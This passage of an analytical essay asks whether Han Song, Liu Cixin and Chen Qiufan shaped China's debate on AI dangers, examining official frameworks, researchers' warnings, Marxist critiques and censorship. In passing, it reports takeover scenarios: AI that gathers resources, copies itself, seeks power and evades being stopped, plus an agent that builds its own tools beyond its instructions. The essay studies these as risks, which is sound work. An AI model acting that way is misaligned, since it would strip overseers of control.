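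Zhou described the same process in software. He said AI wrote code faster than he could read it. Programmers would delegate some of the work, then all of it, and lose the skill, and people might eventually lose control of software altogether. He was also struck by OpenClaw, an AI agent that Chinese users call "the lobster", because it could write a new tool for itself when it couldn't find one that suited its instructions. His example makes Chen's point about intentions less reassuring, because an agent that has no intentions of its own and waits for instructions may still carry them out in a way its user never imagined.

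Zhang disagreed with both of them. He said that machines had always made up for human weaknesses, that AI now did so for memory and intelligence, and that people would deal with the threats once they recognised them. This assumes that people will recognise the threats while they still have the skills to act, which Liu doubted. Zhang himself later asked where the next generation of experts would come from if beginners no longer did the basic work.

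### Whether it would be a loss

"That future may not belong to humans, but it is still meaningful," Liu told People's Daily in October 2026, according to Chen Xi (2026), in *AI points to the future of Earth's civilization*, a report in Global Times. He argued that human strength and intelligence have limits, and that evolution fitted people for the Earth and not for the universe. At the panel in March he had said that any future without interstellar travel would be bleak. A machine civilisation would be a success if the aim is for some intelligence from Earth to reach the stars, but someone who cares more about the people now living here has no reason to agree.

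Liu's own view does not seem entirely settled. In the same interview he said that if AI quickly surpassed humans while they stayed as they were, it would become the alien, and survival would be the first question. He also suggested a way out through brain-computer interfaces: "If we cannot beat it, we can join it." But in March, when Mi proposed that humans and AI would merge, Liu said people might be telling themselves this for comfort. He said AI might go by like an express train that never stops, and that adding a little human intelligence to something so far ahead would hardly matter. He may have changed his mind over the summer, or simply felt more hopeful that day.

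Chen thinks people will keep a role. In *人工智能时代的科幻创作* (2025), an article for a journal of science writing, he responds to the historian Yuval Harari's fear of a "useless class" whose work nobody needs. Chen thinks the fear comes partly from misunderstanding creativity, which involves giving things meaning as well as making new things. In his view, human authors bring feelings that come from experience, a sense of what is good for people, and a culture to pass on. This is a fair defence of novelists, but it is weaker for a clerk or a programmer, whose employer mostly pays for the output and may not care what it meant to anyone.

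### What they would do about it

At Tencent, Han recommended personal virtues, mainly humility and alertness, whereas Liu wants to change the economy. On the panel, Liu said the old rule that those who do not work shall not eat might have to go, because only a minority would have jobs. If society failed to adapt, he expected unrest like that of the Luddites, the English workers who smashed machines during the Industrial Revolution. If it succeeded, most people might sink into technological comfort, and he could not say which outcome was more dangerous. The second resembles the technological alienation in Han's novels.

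Chen puts more faith in stories. His best-known attempt to use them is *AI 2041*, written with the computer scientist and investor Kai-Fu Lee and published in Chinese in 2022. The book pairs ten stories, set in different countries, with explanations of the technology. One story, set in Mumbai, is about whether AI would strengthen or weaken the caste system. Another, set in Nigeria, is about deepfakes, convincing fake videos made with AI. In these stories the danger comes more from prejudice and misuse than from machines that nobody can stop.

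In an April 2025 article for Science and Technology Daily, Chen wrote that the West dominates the stories people tell about AI and that China needs its own. He hopes such fiction can help the public understand AI rationally, offer policymakers other ways of looking at it, and let people think in advance about how to govern it. In the journal article he calls the larger aim "narrative sovereignty", meaning a country's power to speak for itself about technology. He begins and ends that article with quotations from Xi Jinping. In one, Xi makes security a bottom line, which Chen takes to mean that science fiction should warn people about the risks of AI.

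That is a clever way to give warnings official backing, and Chen may believe it. He had doubted technology companies long before, and told Wired that their ideals had seemed to him "ultimately hollow at the core". But helping policymakers is still only an ambition in these articles, and Chen names no official who changed their mind after reading a story.

Chen's journal article does describe a case in which writers brought about change, though not through their fiction. In 2024 the online publisher Tomato Novel added a clause to its contracts that let it train AI on authors' work without paying them. Thousands of authors stopped posting new chapters. According to Chen, the company gave way and promised to ask for consent and to pay.

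On the podcast Chen also discussed alignment, the effort to make AI act on human values. He pointed out that people in different countries have never agreed on one set of values to teach it, and he wanted anthropologists, psychologists and sociologists to have a say as well as engineers. This is his most direct contribution to the debate on AI safety, though he made it in English to an international audience.

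### Whom the media quote, and why

Two news searches give a rough idea of how often each writer comes up. A Chinese search for 科幻作家 韩松 人工智能 ("science fiction writer, Han Song, artificial intelligence") found nine items from June to December 2026, three about Liu and one about Chen. None was visibly about Han, although his name was in the query. An English search for "Han Song science fiction writer AI" also found nine items, two about Chen and one about Liu. The only one about Han was his entry in The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction.

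These counts cannot show how often newspapers quote each man. There were only nine results and no equivalent searches for Liu or Chen by name, and 2026 was the twentieth anniversary of *The Three-Body Problem*, which gave editors a reason to call Liu. The Chinese search found no recent remarks by Han on AI, or anyone quoting them, but such remarks may well exist in print or on social media.

The purposes of the quotations differ more clearly. Newspapers ask Liu, as a famous author, whether AI will replace people like him. For example, People's Daily ran a feature on him on 10 October 2026, and two days later Chen Xi's report in Global Times opened with his statement about a future without humans, in which he suggested that AI might succeed humanity. The report then turned to when China would produce another *Three-Body Problem*, which, according to the report, people were also discussing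 on social media after the interview. Most of the article was about literary exports and film.

The venture capital firm 纪源资本 has also drawn on Liu Cixin's fiction. Its article *刘慈欣谈AI* (December 2026), on the news site Phoenix (凤凰网), compared the alien weapons in his trilogy with future AI, though the firm admitted that most of this technology was not AI. Liu had recently told an interviewer that he would give AI more space if he were writing science fiction now.

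Chen more often presents his views in his own words. Science and Technology Daily and the science-writing journal both printed his arguments under his own name, at enough length for him to discuss governance. Global Times interviewed him in September 2026 in connection with a prize, and they talked mostly about literature.

Han's remarks have reached readers less directly. Tencent's event led to a Chinese book, *Future Habitat*, which includes his speech. Pekingnology, an English-language newsletter whose editor had worked with Han at Xinhua, later published a translation and ended it with an invitation to buy two of his novels. The Sinotopia essay was published in Hong Kong and the interview about DeepSeek in New York. Mainland newspapers still quote him, but when Science and Technology Daily did so at the Xingyun Awards in 2024, he was talking about national rejuvenation.

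## What has shaped China's debate on AI's dangers, 2017 to 2026

### Four traces of influence

If Han, Liu or Chen Qiufan had not only been quoted but had changed what people in China argue or decide about AI's dangers, at least one of four traces should exist:

1. An official document names the writer.
2. AI researchers name him when they discuss risk.
3. Other people take up one of his phrases or scenarios.
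4. A survey measures a change in public attitudes that goes back to his work.

A document may mention a name only for show, and people can use a phrase to mean something very different from what its author meant. A measured change in attitudes would be the best evidence of influence, but hardly anyone tries to collect it.

A writer could also have influence without any public record of it. The Communist Party has long let intellectuals shape policy through internal channels, as the China scholar Nicholas Bequelin notes in The Ideas Letter's *Shooting the Suns*. Xinhua, where Han works, writes confidential reports for officials as well as news for the public. Nothing suggests that Han has written such a report about AI, but outsiders would probably not know if he had.

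### What the official documents fear

China's main documents on AI name more dangers as the years go on, and each gives a different reason for its existence.

| Document | Who issued it | Main dangers | Stated basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI development plan, 2017 | State Council | Jobs, privacy, social stability, "robot alienation" | National strategy |
| Ethical norms, 2021 | Expert committee under the science ministry | Unfairness, loss of privacy, systems people cannot stop | The 2017 plan and principles of 2019 |
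| Interim rules on generative AI, 2023 | Cyberspace Administration and six other agencies | Forbidden political content, discrimination, minors' dependence on AI | Laws on cybersecurity, data and personal information |
| AI Safety Governance Framework, 2024 | TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee | Technical faults, misuse, AI that seizes control | China's Global AI Governance Initiative |
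| Framework 2.0, 2025 | TC260 and the national computer emergency centre | The same, with more on weapons, work and emotional dependence | Unexpectedly fast progress in AI |

China's State Council focused mostly on growth in its *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (2017), which aimed for the core AI industry to exceed a trillion yuan by 2030. The council told officials to concentrate on employment in the near term and on social ethics in the long term.

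The plan also contains 异化 (alienation), the word critics use about Han's characters, as in "technological alienation." In a sentence on international cooperation, the State Council asks for more study of "robot alienation" (机器人异化), in which the robot becomes alien. It does not define the phrase, which probably refers to machines that turn on people or stop behaving as intended. That is closer to loss of control than to technological alienation, so the shared word proves nothing about Han.

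In another passage, the State Council welcomed the prospect that AI would track "group cognition and psychological changes" and so help the government keep society stable. Han had treated this as a danger in *Red Star Over America*, where the network Amanduo does much the same until it goes mad.

The 2021 norms gave people the right to refuse an AI service, leave an interaction and shut a system down. The 2023 rules, the only binding ones in the table, mainly regulate the content a chatbot may produce.

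TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) ends a long list of risks with runaway AI, which may acquire resources, copy itself, become self-aware, seek power and try to take control from humans. The self-awareness sounds like fiction, but it is too common there to be evidence of Han's influence. His Amanduo and Siming both become self-aware, as do machines in many foreign films, and TC260 names no source.

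The September 2025 revision put more emphasis on human control. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, report that a new appendix lists human control first among the principles for trustworthy AI, and that TC260 suggests circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations. They also found a new concern that relying on AI could weaken people's ability to learn, do research and create. Jiang (2025), in *Framework seeks to keep AI in line*, quotes a passage on people who become emotionally dependent on humanlike products.

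These last two worries come close to technological alienation, but Marx is a more obvious source for them than Han. In the passage on employment that Jiang quotes, TC260 writes that AI is changing the "forces and relations of production" and weakening the value of labour. This is Marx's vocabulary, which every Chinese official learns. The preface cites reasoning models and powerful open-source models that are cheap to run as the reasons the framework needed revising after only a year.

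By late 2026 the government was describing AI's dangers in terms of its own security. In September Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an essay that named six main risks, including one to the political regime, according to Rao's *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (2026). China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) reported that he wanted a comprehensive risk control system set up quickly. In July Xi Jinping had told the World AI Conference that human wisdom and international consensus should guide AI, according to Chen and Gu's *China advances global AI governance on all fronts* (2026). The official position was therefore to develop AI fast while keeping it under human control. Puel's *La grande peur de Xi face à l'IA* (2026) argues that the race for AI cannot be separated from the need to preserve the Party's control.

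None of the three novelists appears in the opening or closing chapters of the 2017 plan, in the 2024 list of risks, or in Jiang's or Sheehan and Singer's accounts of the revision. Sheehan and Singer describe the contributors to Framework 2.0 as laboratories, universities, companies such as Alibaba and Huawei, and technical bodies close to the government. Novelists might have influenced some of the people involved years earlier, but they do not seem to have contributed to the framework directly.

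### What researchers warn about

Zeng Yi, who studies AI at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, told the United Nations Security Council in July 2023 that AI carried a risk of human extinction. He argued that in the near term people had found no way to protect themselves from systems that exploit human weaknesses, and that in the long term nobody had given a superintelligence a practical reason to protect humans.

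Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner, and Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of Baidu who now works at Tsinghua University, helped write *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, which the journal *Science* published in May 2024. The paper argues that developers do not know how to make an advanced system pursue the goals they intend. A system with the wrong goals could win people's trust, gather money and computing power, and copy itself to other machines before anyone stopped it. The paper estimates that only 1 to 3 per cent of AI publications deal with safety.

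That March, Yao and Zhang had also signed a statement in Beijing saying that no AI should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help. The signatories compared the task to the Cold War cooperation between scientists and governments to avoid nuclear disaster. Six months later, TC260 listed self-replication and the pursuit of power among the risks of AI. The researchers are much more likely sources for that passage than any novelist, though the same ideas had circulated abroad for years and TC260 could have found them there.

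Chen Deli, a senior researcher at DeepSeek, told the World Internet Conference in November 2025 that he was optimistic about AI but pessimistic about its effect on society. He expected AI to threaten some jobs within five to ten years and most of the rest within ten to twenty, and wanted technology companies to warn the public. Thorbecke (2025), in *DeepSeek Is Warning of a Jobpocalypse*, thought the speech deserved attention partly because the company says so little in public.

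These researchers base their arguments on how AI systems behave and what employers will do with them, not on Chinese science fiction. Liu has come closest to being heard by technologists, on the panel in March 2026, but nobody has reported that the discussion changed a product or a policy. Chen Qiufan co-wrote *AI 2041* with an AI scientist, so at least one expert thought fiction was a good way to explain the technology. No AI researcher in this material cites Han on risk.

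All three do appear within the first dozen pages of a Finnish master's thesis, Nummi's *Sociotechnical Imaginaries in Contemporary Chinese Science Fiction* (2022). Nummi begins the introduction with a quotation from Liu, opens the argument with the plot of *Red Star Over America*, and cites *AI 2041* on the need for understanding between China and the United States. But Nummi's analysis of AI uses stories by Fei Dao and Xia Jia. The thesis is a fair example of citation without much influence, since its argument would hold without the three names.

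### Chernobyl, paperclips and MOSS

People who write about AI risk in China mostly borrow images from sources other than Han Song's fiction. Weng Chunlu, a doctoral student at the Central Party School, which trains senior officials, warns of an AI "Chernobyl accident" in *从二阶防控到四阶规避* (2025). Weng uses the comparison to argue for making algorithms transparent, planning for the worst and keeping harm from passing to later generations. A real accident is more useful to a specialist in security law than an invented one because investigators have worked out what went wrong.

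Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025) also defines loss of control without drawing on fiction. It finds no established definition of the term as applied to AI in Chinese writing, so it starts with the ordinary meaning of "control", consults a work on command and control technology, and derives "loss of control" as the opposite. It distinguishes between a machine ceasing to follow rules or human wishes and people losing the ability to manage it.

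Invented scenarios can enter the Chinese debate in ways that a reader can trace. One example is the "paperclip maximiser", a thought experiment that the philosopher Nick Bostrom made famous, in which an AI with the single goal of making paperclips consumes everything else, including people. Wang Xingfu, a Marxist philosopher at Fudan University in Shanghai, uses it in *AI 时代的技术突破与风险反思* (2025) while explaining the fears of the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton.

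Liu's fiction has left some traces of this kind. Chinese businesspeople use his term "dimensional strike" (降维打击), an alien attack that flattens space, to describe a company crushing weaker rivals. In February 2023 a team at Fudan named its chatbot MOSS after the AI in the films of *The Wandering Earth*. The name is a strange choice for an assistant, since in the second film MOSS helps cause the disasters that humanity has to survive. The film-makers added MOSS, which is not in Liu's original story. The venture capital firm that compared his alien weapons with future AI came closer to using his fiction to think about danger, but it reported no change in how it invests.

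None of these documents and articles contains a phrase or scenario borrowed from Han or Chen. Han did not coin "Gloomy China" or "Sinotopia", so using either term would not count as borrowing from him.

### Marxists on automation

Chinese Marxists, who have their own reasons to write about alienation, are the most likely to share Han's theme. In *社会生产的自动化及其后果* (2026), Hu Daping and Wang Xiaochun of Nanjing University trace automation from Marx's factory to a society that runs on networks and AI. They argue that machines first took over making goods and have now begun to take over making meaning, which leaves people under great pressure and with very little contact with each other.

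Some of Hu and Wang's examples would fit in Han's speech at Tencent. They write that mobile phones stop people from missing their relatives but also from thinking about them, because a relative who is always within reach no longer needs a visit. Han had called the phone a new organ of the human body, making the machine part of the person. Hu and Wang reverse this by calling consumers organs of the network, following Marx, who described factory workers as organs of the machine. Marx's influence on all three writers and their experience of the same phones are enough to explain the likeness.

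They cite Marx, Herbert Marcuse, Jacques Ellul, Michel Foucault and Jean Baudrillard, and for fiction *The Matrix*, *Surrogates*, *I, Robot* and an episode of *Black Mirror*. They mention no Chinese science fiction writer. They use *I, Robot* partly as a contrast to their own account, in which technology escapes control without becoming conscious, because companies have to keep innovating to survive and customers have to keep upgrading, until nobody is in a position to decide. Unlike Han at Tencent, they explain what drives the process.

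Wang Xingfu is more alarmed. He warns of mass unemployment, false information and AI control of nuclear weapons, and argues that morality should rest on fear of human destruction instead of hope for a better tomorrow. He also fears that politicians and technology oligarchs will use AI to make tyranny permanent, whereas until now even the worst ruler has had to die. In *Dead Souls*, Han imagines a hospital that abolishes natural death, but Wang does not mention it. He cites Hinton, Walter Benjamin and Slavoj Žižek, but no fiction.

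### The riders trapped in the system

One magazine article did have a traceable influence. "Delivery riders, trapped in the system", published by *Renwu* (人物) in September 2020, was a long investigation of the software that assigns food couriers their orders and deadlines. The maximum time for a three-kilometre delivery had fallen from an hour in 2016 to 38 minutes in 2018. Riders met the new limits by speeding and running red lights, and their delivery times then made the limits appear realistic in the software's data. Like the train in Han's fiction, the software wore people out while working as intended.

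The delivery company Ele.me responded within a day by adding a button that let customers offer to wait another five or ten minutes. Its rival Meituan promised riders eight minutes of leeway. People came to commonly describe other kinds of workers as "trapped in the system" too. In July 2021 the market regulator and other bodies told platforms to relax deadlines and not to judge riders by the "strictest algorithm". Rules on recommendation algorithms, in force from March 2022, required platforms to improve how they assign orders and set pay and hours.

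The companies made their concessions in response to the article. It probably also influenced the rules, but this is harder to prove because neither set mentions *Renwu* and the government was already disciplining internet platforms. In April 2021, television viewers also watched a Beijing labour official work as a rider for twelve hours and earn 41 yuan.

The article had advantages over a novel because it gave figures and named two companies, each of which could change a setting the next morning. No company could change the silent family dinner in Han's speech that way.

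### Does science fiction mislead people about AI?

Xu Yingjin, a philosopher at Fudan, believes that science fiction has had a large and mostly bad effect on public opinion. In *阐释的偏差* (2022), Xu argues that films have to simplify AI because audiences won't watch a five-minute explanation of neural networks, so directors turn the AI into a character. Viewers come to believe that AI looks human, that it sees everything and will use this to oppress people, and that it talks and feels with ease. Xu thinks this leaves them with needless hope or panic.

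Xu finds the same errors outside film. Journalists turned the robot Sophia, which Saudi Arabia made a citizen in 2017, into a celebrity, and they reported the Go program AlphaGo's wins as victories of machines over humanity. Xu also thinks that campaigners against "killer robots" imagine the drones in the film *Oblivion*, whereas real ones would still attack targets that commanders had chosen.

Part of Xu's argument soon became dated. Xu wrote in August 2022 that existing technology could hardly produce software that chats as freely as the software in the film *Her*, and ChatGPT came out three months later. Xu is also cautious about the future and accepts that films have a natural right to imagine it, but objects that they skip the technical steps.

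That complaint matters less when a story is used to raise a question than when it is used to make a prediction. Liu's road of no return requires only that people keep delegating decisions, whatever the machine looks like. *I, Robot* gets the engineering wrong, but Xu's own article shows that its philosophical problem is still worth discussing. An AI in the film decides to kill some people for the good of the rest, and Xu explains that its reasoning fails because it counts people as consumers but not as producers.

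Associating a warning about AI with science fiction can also make it less credible. The translator David Cowhig, introducing Chinese texts on AI policy in *2026: Preventing AI Doomsday?* (2026), compares talk of doom to monster movies and calls it a distraction. Even an official who had read the novelists might have good reason not to mention them when trying to get colleagues to take loss of control seriously.

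Xu offers no measurements of public opinion, and all the films in the article are foreign. The article covers films because they reach more people than books do, so even if Xu is right, a novelist like Han would have only a small share of the effect. Nummi's review of research on Chinese attitudes mentions a 2016 Pew survey in which Chinese respondents were hopeful about their country's rise and worried about consumer safety and pollution, but Nummi complains that researchers know little about how citizens think about AI. Neither Xu nor Nummi cites a survey that asked Chinese people whether fiction had changed their view. Even a poll that found Han's readers more worried than other people would not show that his books caused the worry, because worried people may be the ones who choose them.

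### Which warnings get through

The state supports science fiction and also tells writers what purpose it should serve. In August 2020 the national film authority and the China Association for Science and Technology issued ten measures to help science fiction films, and asked for work that would spread Chinese values and a scientific spirit. In its 2017 plan, the State Council had already told the media to publicise progress in AI until its healthy development became "a consensus in all of society". Even so, novelists can be gloomy at conventions with official backing, as Liu was in March 2026.

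Censorship has shaped the debate more directly. In September 2025 the Cyberspace Administration began a two-month campaign against posts that stir up hostility or despair, including the claim that hard work is useless. The New York Times (2025) reported in October on the penalties for pessimistic posts. The same agency guided work on Framework 2.0, also published in September. Experts could therefore write that AI was reducing the value of labour, while a user who concluded that trying was pointless risked a penalty.

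Thorbecke overstates the case when she calls the social harm that Chen Deli described a topic Beijing has "spent years trying to bury". Two days after her column, the state-run China Daily printed, in English, the framework's warning about labour. A Shanghai journal published Wang Xingfu's fears of extinction. The authorities seem to care less about what the danger is than about who describes it, how many people they reach, and whether they offer a remedy. Bequelin observes that the authorities have never aimed at total censorship, only at keeping bursts of anger from turning into a lasting memory of resistance.

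Under these conditions, loss of control is the easier danger to discuss. It gives engineers a problem to solve and the Party a reason to supervise them. Technological alienation is more awkward to discuss because it implies that modernisation can succeed and still make people miserable. Mainland critics' caution about the politics of *Hospital* fits this pattern. But no one is known to have been penalised during the 2025 campaign for posting about Han's novels, and the earlier emptying of his Weibo account had no stated connection with AI.
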